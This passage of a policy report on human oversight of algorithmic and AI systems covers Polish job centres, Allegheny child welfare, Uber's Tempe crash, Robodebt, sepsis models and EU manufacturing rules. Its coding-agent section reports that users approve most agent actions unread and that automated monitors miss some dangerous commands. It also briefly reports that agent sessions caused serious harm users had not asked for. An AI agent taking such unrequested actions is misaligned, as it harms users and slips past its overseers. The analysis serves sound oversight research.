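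### Polish counsellors and a result they could change

From 2014 to 2019, job centres in Poland used a scoring system to sort unemployed people into three groups. The system used a questionnaire and a points formula rather than AI, but the counsellors were in much the same position as overseers under Article 14 because they could change the computer's proposed result.

AlgorithmWatch's *Poland* reports that the first group was for unemployed people who could find work fairly quickly and the second for those who needed more help. The third group, around 30 per cent of the unemployed, faced serious difficulties such as chronic illness or addiction. In practice, job centres offered this group very little, and its members had no right to appeal their classification.

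The software took eight of its 24 answers from existing records, and the counsellor filled in the other 16 from fixed lists during an interview. Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska, in *Changing social citizenship through information technology*, cite ministry figures from 2015 showing that counsellors changed only 0.58 per cent of the results. Yet 49.3 per cent of counsellors had changed at least one, which shows that many knew how to do so.

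Changing a result took more effort than accepting it. The counsellor had to type a justification, and she saw a green on-screen warning that the system registered every change. AlgorithmWatch reports that staff also feared repercussions from their supervisors if somebody later questioned the decision. Counsellors also had little time, with an average of 234 unemployed people each in 2014. In December of that year, the average interview lasted 5.2 minutes, or about 20 seconds per question the counsellor had to fill in. A year later, most interviews took four minutes at most.

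In an official evaluation, 44 per cent of job centres called the system useless in their daily work and 80 per cent wanted it changed, so the low rate doesn't mean that counsellors thought it worked well.

Counsellors could also influence the result through the answers they entered. The list of 22 obstacles to finding work did not include homelessness or a criminal record. For a homeless person, one counsellor ticked "too much competition" or a lack of job-seeking skills, depending on what she took the main problem to be. Another approach was to make sure the person ended up in the third group, whatever the automatic score. This kind of steering doesn't appear in the override rate. It also did not necessarily benefit the unemployed person, since the third group got the least help and the person could not see which answers the counsellor had ticked.

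Logging both the proposed and the final action, as AESIA advises, would not have revealed this. The two would match because the counsellor had already shaped the proposal. A log would also have to record changes to the inputs, and even then it could not show what the person had said in the interview.

Poland's Supreme Audit Office found the system ineffective and potentially discriminatory, with single mothers, disabled people and rural residents more likely to be placed in the third group. In 2018 the constitutional court ruled against the system on the formal ground that parliament, not the government, should have defined which data it used. The government then decided to abolish it.

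### Wrong scores at a child-welfare hotline

Staff at the child-welfare hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, decide which reports of possible abuse or neglect to investigate. Since August 2016, they have had a score from 1 to 20 that estimates the risk of later harm, based on the likelihood that a child will be removed from home or reported again. During the period studied, a score of 18 or more for removal produced a "mandatory" flag, but staff could still close a flagged case if a supervisor approved.

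For a time, a technical fault fed wrong data into the model, often zeros in place of real values, so some families got the wrong score. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) later recalculated what the scores should have been and compared them with what staff did, a study that researchers could not ethically have set up by planting such errors in real reports of child abuse.

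Staff sent 66 per cent of all flagged cases for investigation, and they sent 57 per cent of the cases that had been flagged in error. They were therefore only somewhat better than chance at recognising false flags.

Staff did much better with scores that were too low. Among families shown a score between 11 and 15, they investigated almost 60 per cent of those whose score should have been higher, compared with around 30 per cent of the rest. Social workers then visited the investigated families and opened a case for more than half of those whose score was too low, but for only 15 per cent of the others. This is the best evidence that staff were right to disagree, because it rests on a visit to the family as well as a recalculated score. But it covers only families that staff chose to investigate, so it can't show how many others they missed.

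Staff had not ignored the tool. After its launch, the share of cases deserving a flag that were investigated rose from 58 to 71 per cent, while the share of all cases investigated stayed at around 45 per cent. The "correct" score is only what the model would have produced without the fault, and most of the errors were small.

### Why the two groups differed

The two workplaces differed in several ways at once:

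| | Polish job centres | Allegheny hotline |
|---|---|---|
| Information besides the result | A short interview and registration data | The caller's account and hundreds of items of data on the family |
| Time | About five minutes per interview | Apparently enough to look through the data |
| Cost of disagreeing | A written justification and a logged change | A supervisor's approval to close a flagged case |
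| How often staff departed from the result | 0.58% of all results | 34% of flagged cases |

The rates in the last row are not strictly comparable, because the Polish figure covers every result while the Allegheny figure covers only the cases with the highest scores. In Allegheny, the score was also only one of several considerations, so a worker could accept that a family was high-risk and still have a good reason not to investigate.

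De-Arteaga and colleagues attribute the good results partly to the data system. Even when the model received a zero for a family's past contact with child welfare, staff could look up the correct history. Staff had also learned to make these decisions before the tool existed, and De-Arteaga and colleagues ask whether people hired later would do as well. A deployer that replaces experienced staff after introducing a system could lose this protection even if the software stays the same.

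Of the four conditions that Sterz and colleagues set out, the Polish counsellors had causal power, at least formally. Their epistemic access was poor, because they knew little about a person beyond what the formula had already taken into account. They also had personal reasons not to change the result. *How Context Matters*, another study of the Polish system, likewise argues that researchers have concentrated on cognitive limits and neglected context. It traces the quality of oversight to policy, organisational, professional and technological factors.

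Probably no single measure would have fixed the Polish oversight. If the ministry had dropped the written justification, counsellors could have disagreed more easily, but they would still have had only five minutes to decide whether they should. Longer interviews would have given them better information but would not have protected them from their supervisors. In Allegheny, access to the data probably mattered most, but only because staff had the time and experience to use it. Two cases with so many differences can't prove that technical and organisational measures depend on each other, but they are consistent with that view.

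Oversight in Poland was badly matched to a risk the ministry could foresee. The ministry's own rules shut about a third of unemployed people out of most programmes, and it gave understaffed job centres extra work but no extra staff. Allegheny put its additional check on decisions to close the most worrying cases, which makes sense if the worst error is to leave a child in danger. It had no similar check on needless investigations, which can also harm a family.

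### What an override rate can show

Like the override frequency in the EDPS checklist, the Polish and Allegheny rates do not show whether the overrides were right. Suppose an office handles 1,000 cases, the system gets 60 wrong and overseers change 60 results. The override rate is 6 per cent whether they changed the 60 wrong results, leaving no errors, or 60 correct ones, leaving 120 errors.

The rate at which overseers change a system's results sets an upper limit on how many errors they can have corrected. If a system errs in 5 per cent of cases and overseers change 0.58 per cent of its results, they have corrected at most 12 per cent of the errors, even if every change was right. A deployer that knows its system's approximate error rate can therefore tell from a low rate of changes that overseers must be missing many errors, but a high rate of changes does not show that they are catching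 most of them.

Nobody could do this calculation for the Polish system, because there was no agreed standard for a correct result. The ministry had tuned the formula so that a planned share of people fell into each group. In Allegheny, researchers could assess the overrides only because they had the recalculated scores and the outcomes of the visits. Most deployers won't have comparable data unless they plan to collect it.

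### Approving an AI agent's actions

AI coding agents write software and run commands on a user's computer, often for many steps in a row. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) distinguishes three common ways to control them: the user approves each action, another model reviews the actions automatically, or the user sets rules in advance. These agents provide by far the most data on what happens when people have to approve each step, although software development is not on the AI Act's list of high-risk uses.

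Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of Claude Code, the company's coding agent, accept 97 per cent of its requests for permission. That could be reasonable, since most commands are harmless. Anthropic therefore had an outside firm recruit 1,053 paid testers and replace one request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Approving it had no real effect. The testers refused the command in 13.6 per cent of cases, while an automated check blocked 89 per cent of the same commands.

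The testers also refused fewer dangerous commands as the session went on, from about 17 per cent early on to about 5 per cent after 50 or more requests. Fewer requests would therefore probably help, but not nearly enough, because even early in the session testers let about five out of six dangerous commands through.

Anthropic published these figures to justify making the automated check its default, so it had an interest in the result. The testers were not working on their own projects and had nothing to lose from a deleted file, but they knew someone was evaluating them, which should have made them more careful. The developer Simon Willison accepts that constant confirmation requests do not keep people safe but points out that the automated check still let 11 per cent of the dangerous commands through.

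Independent research suggests that developers commonly approve AI agents' actions without close review. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. Among those who carefully reviewed most or all of the code an agent wrote, 61 per cent still often approved at least one type of action without close review. These developers check the code more carefully than what the agent does while producing it, such as reading a file that contains passwords. In interviews for *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), one practitioner said they paid less attention to approval requests as these became familiar, and another said they often approved them without much thought because of deadlines.

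Developers who knew of security incidents or worrying practices approved actions without close review more often than others. This may be because heavy users both hear about more incidents and approve more actions. But knowing about the danger evidently did not make them careful, which is another reason to doubt that a duty covering only awareness of automation bias is enough.

#### What experienced users do instead

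As users gain experience, they tend to approve individual steps less often but interrupt the agent more. In Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), people with fewer than 50 sessions let Claude Code run without any manual approval in roughly 20 per cent of them. By 750 sessions, the share was over 40 per cent. Over a similar range of experience, the share of turns in which users interrupted the agent rose from 5 per cent to around 9 per cent.

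Anthropic interprets this as a change of strategy, from checking every action to watching the work and stepping in when something goes wrong. That is plausible, but some of the extra interruptions may just replace refusals, because someone who has switched off approvals can only stop the agent by interrupting it. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* also stresses that the increase is small. Few of the common reasons for interrupting have much to do with preventing harm. Users most often interrupted to supply missing technical context or a correction (32 per cent of interruptions), and another 17 per cent came because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much.

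Human involvement also fell as tasks became more complex. On Anthropic's platform for other companies' software, people were involved in some way in 87 per cent of actions on the simplest tasks but only 67 per cent on highly complex ones. A rule that scales oversight to difficulty would aim for the opposite, although complexity is not the same as risk, and Claude made these classifications. One reason may be that complex tasks involve more steps, and a person can approve three steps far more easily than 300.

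#### What this means for rules on approval

If overseers of other systems behave like users of coding agents, a provider that follows AESIA's advice to have a person validate each action could let most of the dangerous actions through and still have a complete record of approvals. Its record might even look better than that of a company that makes fewer but more careful checks.

Checkpoints, such as those in Singapore's framework for agents, look more promising. Claude Code users reject 39 per cent of the plans it presents before starting work, but 3 per cent of its requests to take single actions. People evidently read the plans, although many probably reject a plan because they prefer another approach, not because they have spotted a danger. A plan also can't show everything the agent will do.

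Another option is to ask for approval only before irreversible actions. Anthropic estimates that these make up 0.8 per cent of actions on its platform, so a person would have to review about one action in 125. However, a series of reversible actions can still add up to serious harm. Wu and colleagues collected responses on what would make developers grant agents more autonomy, and over half called for agents that are bounded, observable or reversible. These are mostly technical properties.

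Automated review is the most radical alternative because it takes the person out of most decisions. Anthropic found that, among sessions its safety systems had flagged, 6.3 per cent of those with manual approval involved serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4 per cent of those with automated review. Users had chosen the mode themselves, so the two groups may have been doing different work. Anthropic still advises people to check high-stakes changes to live systems personally. Scaling human attention to risk in this way is sensible, but the experiment gives little reason to think people will catch the danger if the check is just one more request to click on.

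### The test car in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber self-driving test car struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked her bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The Uber employee at the wheel had only one job, which was to monitor the car and take over if necessary. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates transport accidents in the United States, published its findings in late 2019.

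Several of the causes were technical. The car's sensors detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact, but the software repeatedly reclassified her as a vehicle, a bicycle or something else. Each time, it discarded the record of her earlier movements, so it failed to predict that she would cross the car's path. It detected an emergency 1.2 seconds before the impact but then waited one second before responding, a delay Uber had built in to prevent sudden braking at false alarms. The operator got an audible alert 0.2 seconds before the car hit Herzberg. Uber had also disabled Volvo's factory-installed emergency braking whenever its own system was driving.

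Other failures were organisational. The operator was looking at her phone for much of the trip. Uber had earlier cut the crew from two people to one. It had cameras in the cars but rarely used the footage to check whether operators were paying attention, and it had no safety division or formal safety plan. The NTSB named the operator's distraction as the probable cause. It found that Uber had contributed by assessing risks poorly, supervising operators ineffectively and failing to deal with their complacency, and it traced these failures to an inadequate safety culture.

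Either a technical or an organisational measure alone might well have saved Herzberg. When Volvo simulated the crash with its own braking system switched on, the car avoided her in 17 of 20 variations and slowed to below 10 miles per hour in the other three. The NTSB also concluded that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe. These findings are evidence against any strong claim that neither kind of measure works alone.

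The decisions that led to the Uber crash depended on each other. Uber could justify the one-second delay in automatic braking only by counting on the operator to brake, yet it had removed her colleague and was not checking whether she watched the road. A risk assessment that covered both decisions should have caught this. After the crash, Uber put a second person back in the car, began monitoring operators in real time, dropped the delay and kept Volvo's braking switched on. It made these changes together, so we can't tell from its later record which mattered most.

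Uber's oversight did not match the risk it knew about. The company relied on the operator as the last protection against a fatal collision, but left this task to one person on a monotonous night-time route with little supervision. Prosecutors nevertheless charged the operator and not the company, and in 2023 she pleaded guilty to endangerment. The EDPS's warning about overseers as "moral crumple zones" fits this case closely, although she did have a duty to watch the road.

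### Robodebt and the removal of human review

Robodebt was an Australian government scheme to recover welfare payments. From 2015 it compared the income people had reported each fortnight with their annual income in tax records. Where the two did not match, it often spread the annual figure evenly across the year and calculated a debt from the average.

This produces false debts for anyone whose income varies. Suppose a woman earns A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year, and for the other half receives benefits and truthfully reports no income. Her annual income is A$26,000, which averages A$1,000 a fortnight. She appears to have hidden A$1,000 in every fortnight she received benefits.

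Before the scheme, officials investigated selected mismatches themselves and could ask employers for pay records. The government removed most of this work and made welfare recipients prove that they owed nothing, sometimes with payslips from years earlier. Cases rose from about 20,000 a year to about 20,000 a week. In 2021 a federal judge found that the government had unlawfully claimed at least A$1.76 billion from about 433,000 people. In 2023 a Royal Commission, a type of public inquiry, condemned the scheme as neither fair nor legal.

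An official put back into the process would have needed the pay records, the time to obtain them and the authority to drop the case. If she had only checked the arithmetic and approved the debt, the claim would have been just as unlawful. The only measure that would clearly have been enough was not using averages as proof of debt. This supports Green's argument that an agency should justify using an algorithm at all before deciding how people will oversee it.

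The gap between oversight and known risk was wider than in Tempe. Government lawyers had advised in 2014, before the scheme began, that debts calculated this way would be inconsistent with the law. The people affected were often poor and had little means to contest a claim, yet the government reduced human review while increasing the number of cases.

In *Access to Welfare Justice after the Robodebt Royal Commission*, Terry Carney assesses the reforms that followed. He thinks they protect individual rights better and may also help with systemic harms, though this is untested. But he argues that they do little about the more powerful structural sources of such failures, and he calls for broader measures. A standard on human oversight has the same limit, since a minister could still ignore legal advice even if the standard required an official to have the power to stop a false debt.

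### Failures that get investigated and successes that don't

Tempe and Robodebt can show how oversight breaks down, but not how often it does or whether the same weaknesses usually lead to harm. Nobody investigated the trips on which an Uber operator braked in time. Other companies may also have had a single operator and poor supervision without a fatal crash, and a count of investigated accidents would leave them out.

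Knowing the outcome also makes causes look more obvious than they were. The one-second delay looks reckless after Herzberg's death, but beforehand it was one of many settings that engineers had chosen to reduce needless braking. Hindsight also makes it easy to pick the single safeguard that would have sufficed, whereas a provider has to choose measures for hundreds of possible failures before knowing what will go wrong. Hindsight is less of a problem with Robodebt, because the legal warning was in writing before the harm occurred.

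The Allegheny study avoids much of the selection problem because it covers errors that staff corrected as well as those they missed. It was possible only because the county disclosed a fault it could have fixed quietly. De-Arteaga and colleagues note that such faults are fairly common but that it is unusual for an organisation to be open about them.

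## Why subject-matter experts are needed to fit measures to their setting

The form that Polish counsellors filled in had no entry for homelessness, which any of them could have pointed out before the ministry finalised the list. Subject-matter experts can judge single outputs, as a radiologist does when she reads a scan alongside its score. They can also help design the oversight, including what triggers an alert, what an explanation shows and when staff should stop using the system.

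Most experiments on overseers test the first role, in which experts are themselves prone to automation bias, but the claim about standards concerns the second. An organisation can have plenty of experts in the first role and none in the second. In Pharmaceutical Online's *What Europe's Draft Annex 22 Actually Asks Of Human Oversight Of AI*, a consultant describes such a case at a European drug maker, where an AI tool rated deviations (departures from manufacturing procedures) as low, medium or high risk. The quality team approved every rating, and each one looked reasonable.

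When the company compared a few months of ratings by site, it noticed that one site had never received a "high" rating. The tool had been trained on data from a plant that made sterile products, but this site did packaging. Its incident reports lacked words the tool relied on, such as "sterile", so serious deviations were rated too low. Someone who knew packaging could probably have predicted this error before the tool was used there. The company now requires a formal assessment before anyone uses the tool at a site it has not been trained on. This is one anonymous case from someone who advises companies on compliance, so it can't show how common the problem is.

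### A general sepsis model and a local one

Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection that doctors need to treat quickly. Epic, an American company that sells patient record software, supplied many hospitals with a model that scores each patient's risk of sepsis. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) tested the model on 38,455 stays at the University of Michigan's hospital, including 2,552 in which patients developed sepsis.

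With the alert set at a score of 6, within Epic's recommended range, the model flagged 18 per cent of stays but caught only 33 per cent of sepsis cases. About one flagged patient in eight had sepsis. An alert is most valuable for patients whom doctors have not given antibiotics in time, and the model caught 183 of these patients, or 7 per cent of all sepsis cases.

Epic objected that the researchers had left out the tuning a hospital has to do before it uses the model, which suggests that the vendor itself accepted that a general setting was not good enough. But changing the threshold could not have solved the problem, because at any threshold, a patient with sepsis had a higher score than a patient without it only 63 per cent of the time, where chance would give 50 per cent. A lower threshold would have caught more cases but caused even more false alarms. Useful expert advice might have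 been to retrain the model or not to use it.

The hospital had already switched the model off in April 2020. Finlayson, Subbaswamy and colleagues (2021) report in *The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence* that the pandemic had changed the mix of patients so much that the model produced many spurious alerts. No provider could have set a rule in advance for when every hospital should switch the model off.

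Duke University Hospital in North Carolina developed its own model, Sepsis Watch, and began using it in the emergency department in November 2018. *"The Human Body Is a Black Box"* (Sendak, Elish and colleagues, 2020) describes how doctors, nurses and engineers worked on it together. The clinicians had to agree on what would count as sepsis before the model could be trained to predict it. They also shaped how staff used the model. The software showed the risk scores to rapid response nurses on a tablet instead of sending doctors another pop-up warning. A nurse looked at the records of high-risk patients and phoned the doctor, who decided on treatment.

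In *Repairing Innovation*, Elish and Watkins (2020) studied how this worked in practice. The nurses had developed skills that nobody had planned for, such as reading up on the patient before calling and finding a moment when the doctor could listen. They also had to be tactful, because a nurse who phones a doctor to suggest a diagnosis goes against the usual hierarchy. An engineer working alone on the alert might well have treated the phone call as a minor detail.

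Neither study compares Sepsis Watch with a version designed without clinicians, and some of the researchers had helped develop Sepsis Watch. The Michigan results also support testing a system locally more strongly than they support involving experts, because a data analyst with access to hospital records could have found the same problems.

#### Newer studies

Interviews can reveal that an alert doesn't give clinicians the help they need. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Human-AI Collaboration in Complex Medical Decision Making*, interviewed six clinicians about a sepsis model. The clinicians disliked getting a finished prediction that competed with their own judgement, and wanted help earlier, while they were still forming hypotheses and gathering data. The researchers then designed an interface that shows how the risk might develop, how uncertain the prediction is and which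 laboratory tests would reduce the uncertainty. Six clinicians are too few to represent the profession, but their complaint led to design changes that improving the alert threshold would not have achieved.

*Impact of a Deep Learning Sepsis Prediction Model on Quality of Care and Survival* (Boussina, Shashikumar and colleagues, 2024) reports patient outcomes after two emergency departments in San Diego introduced a model that alerts nurses and can label a case as indeterminate when the patient's data look unfamiliar. Deaths among sepsis patients were 1.9 percentage points lower than the researchers would have expected without the model (95% confidence interval 0.3 to 3.5). The study compared results before and after the whole arrangement was introduced, so the benefit may come from the model, the alerts to nurses or something else that changed in the same period.

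### Choosing an alert threshold on a ward

An invented example shows what a provider can and can't know when it chooses a threshold. Suppose each month a hospital department treats 1,000 patients, 50 of whom develop sepsis, and its staff have time to check 120 alerts properly. The provider offers two settings. Setting A catches 90 per cent of sepsis cases but flags 30 per cent of patients without sepsis. Setting B catches 70 per cent of cases and flags 8 per cent of patients without sepsis.

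| | Setting A | Setting B |
|---|---|---|
| Sepsis cases flagged, of 50 | 45 | 35 |
| Patients without sepsis flagged, of 950 | 285 | 76 |
| Total alerts | 330 | 111 |
| Alerts that staff check | 120 | 111 |
| Sepsis cases seen, if staff check alerts at random | About 16 | 35 |

A provider worried about missed cases could easily make A the default, but staff would get to only 120 of A's 330 alerts. A random 120 would contain about 16 of the 45 true cases (120 × 45 ÷ 330). With B, staff would check every alert and see more than twice as many true cases.

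The provider can measure the two detection rates, at least on the patients it tested. It doesn't know that staff can check 120 alerts, a number that depends on staffing and on what a proper check involves. If staff could check 257 or more, A would become the better setting even with random checks. The provider also doesn't know how many of the 35 patients the nurses would have recognised without the alerts. If they would have recognised 25, the alerts add only ten.

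Sepsis may also be rarer in another department. If only 10 patients in 1,000 had it, B would produce 86 alerts, of which 7 would be correct. Staff would have to check about 12 alerts to find each true case, compared with about three in the first department, and might reasonably start to ignore the alerts.

Ranking alerts by score would change the result. If both settings are cut-offs on the same score, B's 111 alerts are the top of A's list, so staff who used A but checked only the 120 highest scores would see the same 35 cases and perhaps one more. The choice of threshold would then hardly matter, and staff could read further down the list on a quiet day. But alerts arrive around the clock, and a nurse can't wait until the end of the month to find out which 120 scored highest. She can rank only the patients waiting at the time, so the benefit depends on how many there are. Clinicians need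 to judge how long a patient can safely wait.

A threshold can also be fitted too closely to a ward's current staffing. Setting B suits the existing staff, but it misses 15 patients with sepsis. Setting A would find ten of them if staff could check all 330 alerts. At ten minutes each, the extra 219 checks would take about 37 hours a month. An experienced doctor might say that this is a good use of nursing time, and that the hospital should hire somebody instead of raising the threshold. A data analyst told to work within current staffing would not consider that option.

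Only some of this local knowledge is professional expertise. A manager knows the rota, and an analyst can count sepsis cases once clinicians have defined them. Clinicians are also needed to say what a proper check involves and to judge what a delay or a missed case would mean for the patient. The example therefore supports involving experts in setting a threshold, but not leaving the decision to them alone.

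### A template and its four trials

Gaube and colleagues turned their account of oversight into a template that organisations can fill in. It has sections for the task and the AI system, for the people, technology and organisation that oversee them, and for how overseers monitor the system, assess risk, decide and intervene. The template came out of a 2025 seminar at Schloss Dagstuhl, a computer science centre in Germany. Small teams of co-authors who knew the field in question then tried it on four uses. Each trial contains details that an outsider could easily miss:

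| Trial | Detail from the field | Oversight measure |
|---|---|---|
| Scoring recorded job interviews | Poor sound leads to transcription errors, especially for people whose first language is not English, and these can lower an applicant's score | A warning based on sound quality and word errors; the hiring manager can ignore the score |
| Air traffic control | Aircraft cannot stop in mid-air while somebody repairs the software | A basic backup system that is enough to land every aircraft |
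| Automated insulin delivery | Pressure on the glucose sensor can cause a false low reading | The patient compares the reading with symptoms, checks with a finger prick or switches to manual control |
| Reading head CT scans | Scans sometimes never reach the AI server | The department tracks IT problems and processing times as well as diagnostic errors |

The air traffic trial also shows why designing a stop function requires knowledge of the setting. Stopping a job-screening tool only delays some interviews, but stopping a control room's system without a backup could be more dangerous than leaving it on.

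Gaube and colleagues report that filling in the template revealed risks that people might otherwise have overlooked. In the hiring trial, one such risk was that two designated overseers might each rely on the other to act. They also found that detailed answers required knowledge from people who work directly with the system, technical specialists, and people who know AI governance and ethics. These findings support involving subject-matter experts but not relying on them alone.

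The trials were done on paper, and nobody used the results to run a hospital or a control room. No team without experts filled in the template for comparison. The completed templates also leave the hardest decisions open. None gives a numerical threshold for raising an alert or for staff to stop the system, and the hiring version leaves interventions to each overseer's training, duties and discretion.

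Expertise in these trials mostly meant academic expertise. *Challenges of Human Oversight*, the seminar report by Langer, Dachselt and colleagues, lists 29 participants, nearly all from universities and research institutes. None is listed as coming from an airline, a hospital or a company's human resources department. A professor who studies hiring may not know how many applications a recruiter has to get through in a day.

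The seminar's other working groups also faced questions that depend on the setting. The human resources group could not simply borrow the idea of a "safe state" from machinery, because it is unclear what that means for a system that does not operate in real time. Another group considered someone who remotely supervises a fleet of driverless cars while doing other work. It suggested that before taking over, she should see the type of vehicle, its location, why it needs help and what she could do about it. This is a sensible first list, which people who supervise vehicles for a living could test and correct.

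### Defined duties in medicines manufacturing

The clearest example of rules that give subject-matter experts defined duties is a proposed new annex on AI to the EU's guidelines on good manufacturing practice, which set out how companies should make medicines safely and consistently. According to the European Commission's *Stakeholders' Consultation on EudraLex Volume 4*, inspectors working with the European Medicines Agency (EMA) drafted the annex with PIC/S, an international cooperation scheme for medicines inspectorates.

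PIC/S's *Annex 22* covers AI in critical applications, which directly affect patient safety, product quality or the integrity of data. It allows only models that stay fixed during use and always give the same output for the same input. The draft uses the term "process subject matter expert", and these are the main tasks in which such a person might take part:

| Clause | Task | Expert's role |
|---|---|---|
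| 2.1 | Selecting, training, testing and operating the model | Close cooperation with quality staff, data scientists and IT |
| 3.1 | Describing the intended use, including rare inputs and possible errors | Responsible for whether the description is adequate |
| 4.2 | Setting the criteria for an acceptable result | Responsible for defining them |
| 7.2 | Planning the test | Involved in developing the plan |
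| 8.2 | Reviewing which features drove the model's decisions | None specified |
| 9.2 | Setting the confidence threshold | None specified |

One of the draft's strengths is that the company has to document and approve the intended use and the acceptance criteria before acceptance testing starts, so it can't quietly loosen the criteria after seeing the results. Clause 4.3 also bars the company from setting the criteria below what the existing process achieves. If inspectors currently find 96 per cent of cracked tablets, the company can't accept a camera system that finds 94 per cent. So the company first has to measure how well its inspectors do, which many companies may never have done.

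The draft also covers cases where a company tests a model less thoroughly because an operator makes the decision with the model's help. The company should then monitor the operator's training and performance as it would for any manual process, and the operator may have to review every output, depending on how critical the process is. Pharmaceutical Online describes this as a trade-off between testing the model and monitoring the person. A company therefore can't assume that an expert will make up for weak testing.

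The gaps are in the last two rows. The confidence threshold determines which cases the model should mark as "undecided", much like the alert threshold on the ward, but the draft doesn't make a subject-matter expert responsible for it. The general duty to cooperate may cover the threshold, but it doesn't make any particular person accountable. The draft's glossary also doesn't define "subject-matter expert". ASTM (2020), a non-AI standard on drug-manufacturing systems, defines these experts by both their expertise and their responsibility, and Annex 22 could do the same.

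Pharmaceutical Online reported on 4 November 2026 that the annex was still a draft. The 2025 consultation had drawn about 1,300 comments. EMA had said in February that it expected a final text by the end of 2026, and its notes from that month show that the review was still under way and that industry could still contribute (EMA, 2026).

The draft annex excludes generative AI from critical applications, but this may change. According to EMA's *Good manufacturing practice*, which describes a workshop held on 30 June and 1 July 2026, many of those consulted seemed to support allowing it, and the drafting group asked experts what safeguards this would need. The group also asked how much human oversight would still be necessary once guardrails were in place, and whether some critical decisions are unsuitable for generative AI whatever the safeguards. If the final text allows these models, subject-matter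 experts' duties will become harder, because describing every common and rare input is much more difficult for a system that accepts free text.

### Objections to requiring experts

The most practical objection is cost. A small company that sells software for sorting CVs may not employ a recruiter, and a small deployer may have only one person who knows the job. The company can consult a few customers and spread the cost over all its sales. The deployer's part can also be small. In the sepsis example, staff would need to estimate how many alerts they can check and compare that with the number they get. PIC/S allows some flexibility of this kind. If a company can't fully separate staff who have seen the test data from those who train the model, it may pair anyone who has seen the data with a colleague who has not. PIC/S also bases the required activities on risk, so a trivial use would need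 less expert time.

Experts also disagree. One doctor may think that finding one more case of sepsis is worth 22 extra checks, while another worries about the patients whom nurses neglect in the meantime. Making one person responsible, as the draft annex does for acceptance criteria, produces a decision, but the decision may reflect that person's habits. For test data, the draft suggests that several experts might independently verify the labels. A hospital could take a similar approach to thresholds by asking several clinicians separately, testing the disputed settings for a few weeks without showing staff the alerts, and recording why it chose one. If the clinicians still disagree widely after seeing the results, the hospital has reason to doubt that the alert is ready for use.

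A more serious objection is that professionals share blind spots. The radiology trial of the Dagstuhl template lists "normalisation of deviance" as a risk, where people get so used to a recurring fault that they stop seeing it as one. Experts may also treat current practice as the standard. A rule against any decrease in performance works well for cracked tablets, because everybody agrees on what a crack is. In hiring, the same rule could protect existing discrimination if recruiters judged the software by how often it agreed with their past choices.

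Subject-matter experts often know little about AI. A nurse can explain that she has no time for 330 alerts, but not how the detection rate will change if the provider raises the threshold. In the air traffic trial, Gaube and colleagues deal with this by having system and safety engineers turn controllers' complaints into technical specifications. They also suggest that experienced controllers with technical training could help improve the system. This seems more realistic than expecting every expert to learn data science, though the engineers then need to listen well.

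The last objection is that experts may speak for people who were not consulted. The template has a place for people affected by the system, but the hiring trial gives it to the hiring manager and includes no applicant. An applicant with an accent could have described the transcription problem from experience. In a talk summarised by Langer and colleagues, Motahhare Eslami argued that expert-led audits often miss harms to the public, particularly to marginalised groups, and that ordinary users have found some of these harms themselves. She presented WeAudit, a platform designed with users and industry to help them find such harms together.

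The insulin trial is the exception because the main overseer is the patient, who knows how low blood sugar feels. However, according to the seminar's legal talk, the AI Act does not require private users to carry out human oversight. Patients can contribute knowledge that a doctor lacks without taking over the legal duties of the provider or the hospital.

### What a standard could require

None of this evidence compares teams with subject-matter experts to similar teams without them, so it can't show how much experts improve oversight. It does show that settings chosen without knowledge of the workplace can fail badly, and that people who do the work often have that knowledge. That justifies a duty to consult them on high-risk systems, but not a rule that an expert must sign off on every technical decision.

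For providers, a standard could turn much of this into requirements for the product, which fits the Commission's preference for standards about products over standards about a company's competence. It could require a provider to:

- publish the detection and false alarm rates at several thresholds, with the number of alerts to expect per 1,000 cases;
- let the deployer adjust the threshold within tested limits, and rank waiting cases where a delay could cause harm;
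- record which subject-matter experts and affected people it consulted on alerts, explanations and stopping rules, and what it changed as a result;
- specify the sites and groups of people for which it has tested the system, and provide a way to block use elsewhere until somebody has assessed it.

prEN 18229-3 is meant for all sectors, so general duties like these would have to work for both a hospital and an employer. A supplement for each sector could define relevant expertise in more detail. Recent experience of the task would be a better criterion than seniority, because the head of a department may not have worked a night shift for years.

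The deployer needs duties of its own, which guidance under Article 26 could set out. The people who will use the system could run it silently and count the alerts before it goes live, and again when staffing, patients or the software changes. For a low-risk system, a short conversation with an experienced user might be enough. For one that could cause deaths, the expert should be able to delay the launch. Otherwise, a hospital that has already announced a date may learn that its nurses can check only 120 of 330 alerts and go ahead anyway.

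## How compliance with oversight requirements can be tested

An employer with a screening tool for job applications can show an inspector a training certificate, a job description that lets the recruiter override scores, and a stop button. None of these proves that the recruiter would notice a wrong score. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (Langer, Lazar and Baum, 2025) describes a range of possible tests, with checklists at one extreme and studies that measure whether overseers catch errors at the other. A checklist is cheap, but an auditor who relies on it can approve oversight that doesn't work. Measuring how well overseers catch errors gives much better evidence, but it is expensive and the result may hold only for the setting tested.

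### What a checklist can establish

Langer and colleagues turn parts of Article 14 into three sample items:

- Somebody has made the overseer aware of her tendency to trust AI output too much.
- She has had enough training to understand what the system can and cannot do.
- There is a stop button with which she can intervene.

*Assessing High-Risk AI Systems under the EU AI Act* (2025) includes similar checks. An auditor would confirm that an operator can take control at any time, assess whether operators can supervise the system and intervene when necessary, and check that the organisation has documented its oversight arrangements.

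A tick is stronger evidence for some of these items than for others. An auditor can press the stop button to find out whether it works, but a training record shows only that somebody attended a course. It is hard to confirm that operators are "able to supervise" without some kind of test. The Uber operator in Tempe could take control of the car and had the job of watching the road, so she would have met several of these items.

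A longer list would help only up to a point. Langer and colleagues note that items could be added indefinitely, such as particular skills or a maximum shift length. It is also unclear how often an auditor should repeat the check.

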